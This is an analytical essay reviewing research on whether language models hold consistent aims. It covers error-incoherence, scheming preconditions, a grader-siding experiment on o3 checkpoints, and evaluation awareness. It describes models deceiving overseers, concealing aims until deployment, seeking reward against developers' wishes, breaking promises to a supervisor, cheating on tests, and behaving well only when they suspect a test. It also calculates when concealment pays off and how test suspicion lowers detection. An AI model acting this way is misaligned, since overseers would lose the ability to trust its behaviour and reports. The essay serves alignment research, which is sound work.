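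One of these questions, about being disconnected, comes close to asking for a preference. Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B in almost every sample, which suggests it has no settled view. But the researchers chose this example because it had some of the highest variance in the dataset, so it doesn't show how often such switching happens.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the trend might reflect difficulty. A commenter on LessWrong thought this made the result trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect more consistent misalignment. But a hard question can produce the same wrong answer every time. For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it falls as the test gets harder for the model. It can rise across a group of tests only if more of the failures come from tests that the model sometimes passes.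 The result is therefore a real finding about hard tasks, but it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the variation.

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. Both halves then contained the same questions and had similar average accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

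This largely rules out the explanation that the longer samples came from harder questions. But nobody assigned the lengths at random. Being undecided between several answers may cause a model both to reason for longer and to pick a different answer each time. Some questions may also have only one or two answers that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can. The longer half would then vary more because of the questions themselves, whichever model answered them.

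Comparing reasoning budgets is closer to a proper experiment, because the researchers set them. With a larger budget, models scored better on GPQA, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This drop was much smaller than the rise in error-incoherence from naturally short to naturally long samples. Unusually long reasoning therefore seems to be a sign that a model's answer is unstable, but there is little evidence that a larger budget causes the instability.

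Reasoning budgets may help because they let a model catch its mistakes. The researchers looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", relative to the length of its reasoning. They found no clear relation between this frequency and error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" was more frequent.

Other recent experiments also found little benefit from reasoning. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), models answered questions about places using a short brief. With reasoning turned on, they took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long to respond, but their answers were no more consistent across ten runs. Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning was the second least stable configuration in the study.

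*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities fit together, which is closer to the decision-theoretic sense of coherence. For example, if a model gives a parcel an equal chance of going by road or by rail, and a 20% chance of being late by road and 60% by rail, it should give a 40% chance of being late overall. The two models that came closest to this standard reasoned the least, at about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. When a model reasoned more under one wording of a question than another, its probabilities fitted together no better or worse.

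These results concern facts and forecasts, and may not hold for preferences. In the experiment with pairs of bets, a higher reasoning setting made choices and prices steadier, although many reversals remained. But when models rated cover letters, asking them for reasons sometimes shifted the ratings considerably. Reasoning can make a model's answers vary less from run to run while also changing the answer it usually gives.

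### Averaging several samples

Averaging several samples reduces variation more reliably than reasoning. If E independent samples contribute to an average, the variance falls to 1/E of its original size and the bias stays the same. With squared bias B and variance V for a single sample, error-incoherence becomes

(V/E) / (B + V/E) = V / (E·B + V)

If B and V are both 0.2, variance makes up 50% of the error for one sample, 20% for an average of four, and 3% for an average of 32. Hägele and colleagues checked this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging up to 32 at a time. The variance fell as the formula predicts.

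More averaging can't remove the mistakes that remain, because the model makes them consistently. Averaging is also difficult when a model acts in the world. A user can ask for 32 answers to an exam question, but a model that has deleted a database can't start over.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To test the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easier questions, but on the hardest it stayed flat or rose, and they describe the rise as noisy.

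The rise occurs because bias shrinks faster than variance. If squared bias falls in proportion to N^(−a) as the number of weights N grows, and variance in proportion to N^(−b), then the ratio of variance to squared bias grows as N^(a − b). Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and the two components start equal. A model ten times larger then has 32% of the original squared bias and 63% of the original variance. Its errors are smaller and its answers vary less, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

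This makes the measure a poor guide to whether larger models are more consistent overall. A model that goes from failing a unit test every time to passing it in half of its runs moves from 0% to 50% on this measure, although most people would call that progress. The paper also assumes that the answer key has no mistakes. Any mistakes could distort the results for easy questions, because a large model that knows the right answer would be marked wrong every time.

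In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM accuses the researchers of selective emphasis. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM replies that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved with size. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. With the Llama 3 models on MMLU, it didn't rise even on the hardest group.

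Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher and one of the paper's authors, answered that two of its three main settings show a robust rise. But neither tested a general-purpose language model. One was a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals and companies, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and the raters probably didn't all understand coherence in the same way.

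In the other setting, the synthetic optimiser, models with between 47,000 and 5 million weights learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a four-dimensional quadratic function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

The variance in this experiment comes instead from the different starting points. The models ran at temperature 0, so rerunning one from the same start should give the same path, and the researchers compared the end points from 4,096 different starts. Some small models also got stuck partway, which reduced their variance. RobertM objects that these models missed the target because they lacked the ability, not because they were inclined towards something else. This seems right, and it also applies to the exams. A model that always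 gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has high bias, but it may just have learned a false fact.

On other tests, larger models are usually more consistent. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, the typical variation between runs fell from about 9 percentage points for models with a billion weights to 4 for those with at least 8 billion. Variation also differed by model family, averaging 3.1 points for Gemma 4 and 8.0 for Llama. Gemma 3 1B was moderately stable but had one of the two lowest accuracy scores.

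*BrainBench* (2026), a set of questions that require common sense, reports accuracy alongside a stricter consistency score for answering correctly time after time:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The most accurate of these models is also the most consistent. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gets more answers right than GPT-5.4 and is less likely to repeat its answers. Extended thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points each, but lowered scores on several kinds of question.

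### The dispute over "coherence"

RobertM's other main objection is that the definition has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this. Conversely, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it rarely makes a mistake. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured that a powerful system is incoherent in this sense.

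Sohl-Dickstein replied that it would be a much better position to be in, because any unwanted goal would be less consistent across runs and over time. He also argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. His second argument holds for a model that causes the outcome in most runs, but not for one that acts rarely, like the model that deletes files 3% of the time, since its few failures could all serve the same goal.

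One commenter offered a better argument for the measure. We would expect a highly capable system with a wrong goal to pursue it competently whenever it could, and so to fail in the same direction each time. Another commenter pointed out that varying one's actions can be the best strategy, as when a poker player bluffs at random. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against a single, openly pursued goal, but they are weak evidence about the goals of a model that has a reason to vary what it does.

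Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run are related. Whether errors within a run are related matters for questions about goals, because a model might choose a different goal at the start of each run and pursue it steadily to the end. Its failures would vary between runs, but it could still do organised damage within one. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post on LessWrong, adopts the narrower name and attributes much of the dispute to the many meanings of "coherence".

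Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. They now use "error-incoherence" in much of the paper. In the blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", call the findings "a piece of evidence" about future failures, and acknowledge that researchers can't learn much from the method about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

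The revised paper still concludes that failures on complex tasks will probably "not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". The experiments don't support such a strong statement, because they don't identify the goal, if any, behind a failure. They do show that on long tasks, many failures don't recur when the model tries again, which helps in deciding whether to rerun a task or check it.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that drawing wider lessons is justified because simple measurements often continue to hold as models grow, and are a better basis for prediction than thought experiments. The finding about long tasks may well carry over to stronger models, but a prediction about those models' goals would have to start from a measurement of goals.

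### Short answers and long ones

The length of an answer can also affect which values a model seems to hold. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared one-line decisions with lists of arguments. They tested five base models with fewer than 10 billion weights, such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that was further trained to follow instructions and match human preferences.

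For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to reveal her health status. Revealing it is associated with values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it private is associated with independence and privacy. The dataset covers 301 values. Nair and Wang treated each dilemma as a match between two teams of values and rated every value with TrueSkill, a system designed to rate players of online team games. A value's rating rose when the model chose the action associated with it.

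For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, in an order meant to reflect their own values. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. Nair and Wang ranked a value higher the earlier it tended to appear.

The rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and further training improved the match modestly. Rankings based on 10 and 20 arguments matched each other more closely than rankings based on 5 and 10 did. Long answers were generally less consistent with each other on 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on the everyday dilemmas.

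Some of this disagreement must come from the measurements. The labels for the short answers came with the dataset, while GPT-4o labelled the long ones. The two methods also measure different things, because an argument can come first in a list without being the deciding one. Random variation lowers the correlation further. If repeating each method produced a ranking that correlated at 0.5 with its first, the two methods' rankings would correlate at only about 0.5 even if both measured exactly the same values.

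Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each dilemma at temperature 0.9 and compared the rankings to check for random variation. The trained versions were more consistent than the base models, and OLMo 7B was the least consistent. OLMo also had one of the weakest matches between short and long answers, as we would expect if noise caused part of the mismatch.

The experiment is good reason not to assume that a small model's one-word choices reveal the values it will emphasise in an essay. It is weaker evidence that length itself changes a model's preferences. It did not test the effect of reasoning before an answer, since the researchers varied only the length of the answer.

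Nair and Wang also counted how many decisions the models changed when told which values supported each action. Size had a clearer effect here, with larger models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families usually changing fewer decisions.

### Why utilities can become more orderly at the same time

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices between outcomes fit a utility function better. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are sometimes more error-incoherent, since both can be true of the same models.

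The first reason is that error-incoherence is a share of the error, while the utility research looked at the choices themselves. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model varies less from run to run, so an experimenter would find it more decisive. It also has higher error-incoherence, because its repeated mistakes have decreased proportionally more than its run-to-run variation.

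The second reason is averaging. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to about 20 pooled answers per pair, so the ranking can be stable even if single answers disagree often enough to produce error-incoherence.

The two kinds of experiment also used different questions. Whether a kayak is better than a cloud storage account has no right answer, so there is no bias or error to measure in a model's preference between them. The models in the utility experiments also replied with a single letter, while error-incoherence was highest in the longest stretches of reasoning and action. A model could therefore have an orderly ranking when it answers immediately and a less orderly one after reasoning for an hour.

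An experiment could test this by asking a model to choose between the same pairs of outcomes many times with different reasoning budgets, then fitting a separate ranking for each budget. If the rankings agreed and only the consistency of its choices changed, the model would have one set of preferences that it expresses more or less reliably. If the rankings differed, its preferences would depend on how long it reasoned.

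## Does deceptive alignment need the same aims in every episode?

Deceptive alignment doesn't need the same aims in every episode, but it does need some overlap. If a model behaves well today to get a result later, it must also want that result in some later episode. A model whose preferences change from one run to the next therefore seems less likely to be deceptively aligned. How much the aims must overlap depends on the plan, and some harmful behaviour needs no plan. The most direct evidence about recurring aims comes from a training run at OpenAI, in which later versions of a model more often did what they believed would earn a high score, even against their developers' wishes.

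### Why inconsistency might prevent scheming

Suppose a model wants as many web pages as possible to have green text. If it turns pages green during training, its developers will notice and train the habit away. If it writes ordinary black text for now, they may release it, and in later episodes it will have millions of pages to work on. Writing black text turns no pages green in the present episode. The plan succeeds only if the model also wants green text in a later episode and works out, with no memory of the plan, that it can now act.

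Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* lists three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is an AI in training, care about something beyond the end of the episode, and do well in training because it expects this to give it or other AIs more power later. He thinks such long-range aims could arise by accident, because aims have no time limit by default. A model that wants green text, for example, has no obvious reason to stop wanting it when the chat ends. But training punishes a model for giving up reward now to gain something later, which favours short-sighted aims. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for goal-directed models that are trained by standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

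The aim might fail to recur because a different prompt or random draw brings out a different one, which reruns and rewordings can test. It might also fail to recur because further training changes the weights, a danger Carlsmith discusses at length. Once a model schemes well, it behaves the same in training whether it wants green text or blue text, so training doesn't favour either aim. The aim might then "float around" as training continues. A model that wanted green text and expected this would have less reason to scheme, since its good behaviour could end up serving blue text. But one could also argue that the aim would settle, because training would no longer push it to change. Rerunning a finished model can't show which view is right, because its weights never change.

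Carlsmith also thinks that scheming demands more goal-directedness than many other tasks, which makes it less likely in a model whose aims are messy.

Slama and colleagues tested a weaker precondition, that a model's preferences affect its behaviour at all. The effects they found on accuracy were tiny and contradictory, which is mildly reassuring about their five models, at least when the models reason very little.

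Sohl-Dickstein made the broadest version of the argument in a 2023 essay. He said the usual fears about superintelligent AI assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning it will pursue a fixed goal more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and he expected it to be harder for more complex systems to satisfy. When the language models of the time did something unexpected, it was almost always something ill-conceived that depended on small details of the prompt and the random seed, rather than an attempt to follow some other clear goal.

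He concluded that a supercoherent model with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered. An incoherent model would misbehave throughout its development, so its failures would be less surprising and would look more like industrial accidents.

His evidence was the small survey, which he described as a pilot, in which people judged cleverer entities to be less coherent. He also conceded that a less coherent system could still be more effective. If its effective capability is its raw capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently, a system with a capability of 10 and a share of 0.8 scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 0.3 scores 30. Critics of the essay pressed this point, noting that humans have many conflicting goals and still decide what happens to gorillas. Developers want models that get things done, so they select for effective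 capability, and disorganisation that kept a model from pursuing a harmful aim might also make it hard to sell.

### How many episodes have to agree?

Suppose each episode has the green-text aim with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that n episodes all have it is then sⁿ. An aim present in 90% of episodes is shared by 20 of them only 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Other plans need much less agreement:

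| Share of episodes with the aim | All of 20 have it | At least 15 of 20 have it | At least one of 20 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 12% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | under 0.001% | 2% | over 99% |
| 10% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 88% |

Few deceptive plans need the model to have the aim in all 20 episodes. In an episode where it lacks the aim, the model can't confess to the plan, because it has no memory of one. It writes black text, as a scheming model would during training. Acting on the aim too early is much more likely to expose the model. If this happens in 1% of episodes, 1,000 test runs will almost certainly include a case. Successful concealment therefore depends more on consistent caution than on a consistent aim, and Sohl-Dickstein's argument about early warning is strongest when applied to caution.

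Inconsistency also reduces what a model can expect to gain by waiting. Let c be what the aim loses if the model behaves well now, q the probability that a later episode gets an opportunity, and G the gain if that episode takes it. Waiting pays when

q · s · G > c

With c = 1, q = 0.05 and G = 100, the expected gain is 5 for a perfectly stable aim and 4.5 for one that recurs 90% of the time, so this much instability makes little difference. The incentive disappears only when s, the chance that the aim recurs, falls below 20%, because the expected gain is then less than c. A larger G would lower that threshold.

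The calculation changes if some later episodes have the opposite aim and would use the same opportunity against the first. If a share r of episodes would do as much damage to the aim as the others would do good, the condition becomes

q · (s − r) · G > c

Now suppose the model prefers green text in half of the episodes, prefers to get rid of it in 40%, and doesn't care in the rest. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.5, which is less than the model gives up by scheming. A model whose ranking reverses between prompts therefore has much less reason to scheme than one that only lacks the aim in some episodes. But a model may never do this calculation. It could overestimate its own consistency, as people do, and deceive its developers for a benefit it never gets.

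Harm that needs no plan can occur even if the model has a different motive in each episode, or none. An act with a 1% chance per episode has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, of occurring at least once in 1,000 episodes, and on average it will occur ten times. Rare acts are also easy to miss in testing. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it, while a million conversations will contain about a hundred cases.

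All these figures assume that episodes are independent, which can't be quite right, because every episode runs on the same weights and many have similar prompts. Suppose the aim is always present in 90% of contexts and never in the other 10%. Then 20 episodes in one randomly chosen context would all share it 90% of the time, instead of 12% if they were independent. If a 1% failure rate comes from 1% of prompts that always fail, rerunning one random prompt 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while trying 1,000 different prompts would almost certainly reveal it.

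Episodes also stop being independent when agents can see each other's work. Suppose an agent working alone cheats on a task 2% of the time. Two independent agents would both cheat in 0.04% of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's work and copies a cheat half the time, both would cheat in 1% of cases, 25 times as many. The agents would then act alike without a common plan or the same initial aim. Tests of single agents in fresh chats would miss this copying.

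A shared aim could still be involved. An agent that always wants a high score might copy a cheat because it seems to work. If so, it shouldn't copy a cheat that it has seen a grader reject, but an agent that just imitates its teammates might copy that one too.

### Do small inconsistencies matter?

Most of the inconsistency that researchers have measured is among options of similar value. People show the same pattern, and someone who struggles to choose from a menu can still be firmly committed to looking after their children. One stable aim is enough for scheming, even if the model chooses inconsistently between a car and $3,000.

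This reply correctly describes what scheming requires, but it doesn't show that any model has such an aim. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder for the ones they preferred.

It is also hard to know whether variation on harmless questions extends to questions with high stakes. Developers have little reason to train a model's opinion of kayaks, so its answer may depend on incidental details of the prompt. They have strong reasons to train its answers about harm and honesty, and models asked to play different characters changed their answers about harm much less than those about tradition. But training a model to give good answers about harm more consistently would not make a hidden bad aim more consistent. The shutdown game did at least describe consequences for the model itself, and models' choices in it often changed irregularly as the threat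 grew. That is some evidence against a firm aim of self-preservation in those models, although a game for points is very different from a real threat.

Different aims may also lead to the same behaviour. A model that wants green text in one episode and blue text in another could prefer to avoid retraining in both. Carlsmith considers less standard routes to scheming in which AIs with different aims cooperate because each expects to benefit if AIs gain power, or in which their values are similar by default. Episodes of one model could plausibly have similar values, since they share weights. Cooperation is harder when the aims differ, because the model in the green-text episode has to behave well now and trust that the model in a blue-text episode, which may never know about that behaviour, will still allow some green text.

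The argument from inconsistency also weakens as episodes get longer. A ten-minute chat leaves little time to deceive someone and benefit from it. An agent working on one project for several days could behave well on the first day and act on its aim on the third, remembering throughout what it was doing. Saved notes can have a similar effect across separate runs. For a long-running agent, the aim only needs to last through one run, and reruns of short questions are poor evidence of whether it would. The findings on error-incoherence don't settle this either, since they compare separate runs.

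### Training a model to side with its grader

Carlsmith and Sohl-Dickstein wrote before anyone had measured whether a particular aim recurs as training continues. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published an experiment that comes close to measuring this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. The paper examines whether the trained model does what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards. It calls the second tendency reward-seeking.

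Ordinary tests can't separate the two, because a grader usually rewards what the developers want. So Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as true, and trained the model further on them. One claim was that the grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with a comprehension (a single-line expression) instead of a loop.

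At first they gave each model documents about only one party's preference. This failed, because the model assumed that the other parties agreed. If the grader liked comprehensions, users probably liked them too. The final design therefore put two parties in conflict and trained two copies of the model:

- In the first copy, the documents described a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer loops.
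- In the second copy, they described a grader that prefers loops and users who prefer comprehensions.

If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure is

Δ = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms turn the shares into log-odds, so a change from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%. Reversing both preferences cancels out any general tendency toward comprehensions.

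The researchers applied this to four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of feature, pair of parties and direction. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become better at following whatever the documents described.

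The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, a set of ordinary programming exercises and a coding task with a moral dilemma.

Choosing a coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and it then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, their preferences were the other way round. With about 300 runs per condition, the model broke its promise at these rates:

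| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A single aim, to do what the grader rewards, explains both of the late checkpoint's rates, although an experimenter who looked only at the promises would call the checkpoint very inconsistent about honesty. A model's behaviour can therefore change between two framings while its aim stays the same. This could also be true of many of the framing effects in other experiments. If the prompt changes what the model believes someone wants to hear, a model that always tells people what they want to hear will look as if it has no fixed preferences.

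The rates also give a rough estimate of how often the aim affected the model's behavior. Suppose that in each episode the model follows the grader, follows the leadership, or ignores both and acts the same way in either condition. The difference between the two rates is then the share of episodes in which it follows the grader minus the share in which it follows the leadership. For the late checkpoint, this difference is 78 percentage points. The model can't follow the grader in more than 87% of episodes, so it does so in between 78% and 87% of them. For the early checkpoint, the same reasoning gives between 16% and 40%.

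If episodes were independent, the chance of all 20 runs of the late checkpoint following the grader would be between 0.7% and 6%. But the runs don't need to agree, because each can pursue its own score without relying on any other. In Carlsmith's terms, a model that seeks a high score in the present episode for its own sake is not a schemer, because it has no aims beyond that episode. Højmark and colleagues use a definition that covers both this model and one that seeks reward to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The two would behave alike while a grader was present, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

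The aim also seems to depend on the kind of task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of inputs. A model might think about graders on a coding task like those in its training but never in an ordinary chat. Their second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report, showed the same pattern as the promises, so the tendency isn't specific to one task. But the evidence supports a stable aim mainly in settings that resemble training.

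### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three tests, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model itself, which had learned its role least well and had started from a base that already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that changes in the measure, such as their main result about o3, are more trustworthy than its absolute level.

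They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So similar training produced a strong general aim in one model and a weak one in the other.

The documents themselves may have affected honesty. In the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they mentioned honesty repeatedly. In the late checkpoint, the documents about a grader that rewards finishing left the rate close to where it had started. The late checkpoint may have already acted as if finishing the task was what counted, in which case the documents contained no new information for it.

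*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. That stage did not make Olmo side more with the grader. The result counts against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker, but it doesn't overturn the finding about o3, which was trained differently. It is still unclear how much reinforcement learning, and of what kind, makes a model a reward-seeker.

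### Why varied training might produce one general aim

A later paper from Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), offers a reason why some training runs would produce a general aim and others wouldn't. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures on a trait, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. They predict that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

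Variety in training tasks could matter because it gives narrow tricks fewer chances to earn reward. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, all of one kind. A trick that works only on that kind can earn reward 1,000 times. So can the general strategy of working out what the grader wants, but if the trick is simpler, the model will probably learn the trick. If the 1,000 tasks are instead split evenly among 100 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward just ten times, while the general strategy can still earn it 1,000 times.

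*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model in which the AI starts with a small probability of reasoning about reward at all. The paper examines when this kind of reasoning takes over. More diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward reasoning taking over and not taking over is close to a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

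If the prediction holds for real models, training on a wider range of tasks would make at least one aim more consistent across episodes, even if other preferences stayed as variable as before. This conflicts with Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that broader and more capable systems will be less coherent. A more consistent aim would not be enough to produce a schemer, since an aim can apply in every environment without extending beyond the episode. A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in a full training run. The contrast between o3 and Olmo 3 could be an example of this effect, or it could have a different cause.

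Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, describes current models in similar terms. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points to models that hardcode the answers to tests, train on test data or play down problems in their work. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", in that a single aim does not yet fully explain it, but increasingly like a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation.

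### When the model suspects a test

Any estimate of consistency comes from tests, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that thought a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 likewise treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test, and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often this happens. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it usually does, but if it behaves differently, it could be consistent only in tests.

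Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and does something harmful in 1% of other episodes. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, only 50 runs in a thousand can reveal the harmful behaviour, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Without the suspicion, the chance would be almost 100%. The tests mislead only if the model is suspicious more often in tests than in ordinary use. If it also suspects a test in 95% of real conversations, it will behave just as well in them, and the tests will measure its behaviour accurately.

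Evaluation awareness can also make a model look inconsistent. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A scorer would count the answer as loyalty to users, although the model gave it to please a grader. If the same model takes the prompt at face value in the next run, its answer will flip even though its aim hasn't changed.

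This was one reason for teaching beliefs through documents instead of stating them in the prompt. The prompt then contains no suspicious statement of the belief, and the measure compares two copies of the model on the same task. The task itself can still arouse suspicion. A model asked to make a solemn promise about a file-editing tool might well suspect a test, and a reward-seeking model that does will look for whatever the test is meant to reward.

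Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. An aim can recur in episodes where the model never writes it down, so an experimenter who counts only the written cases will underestimate how consistent it is.
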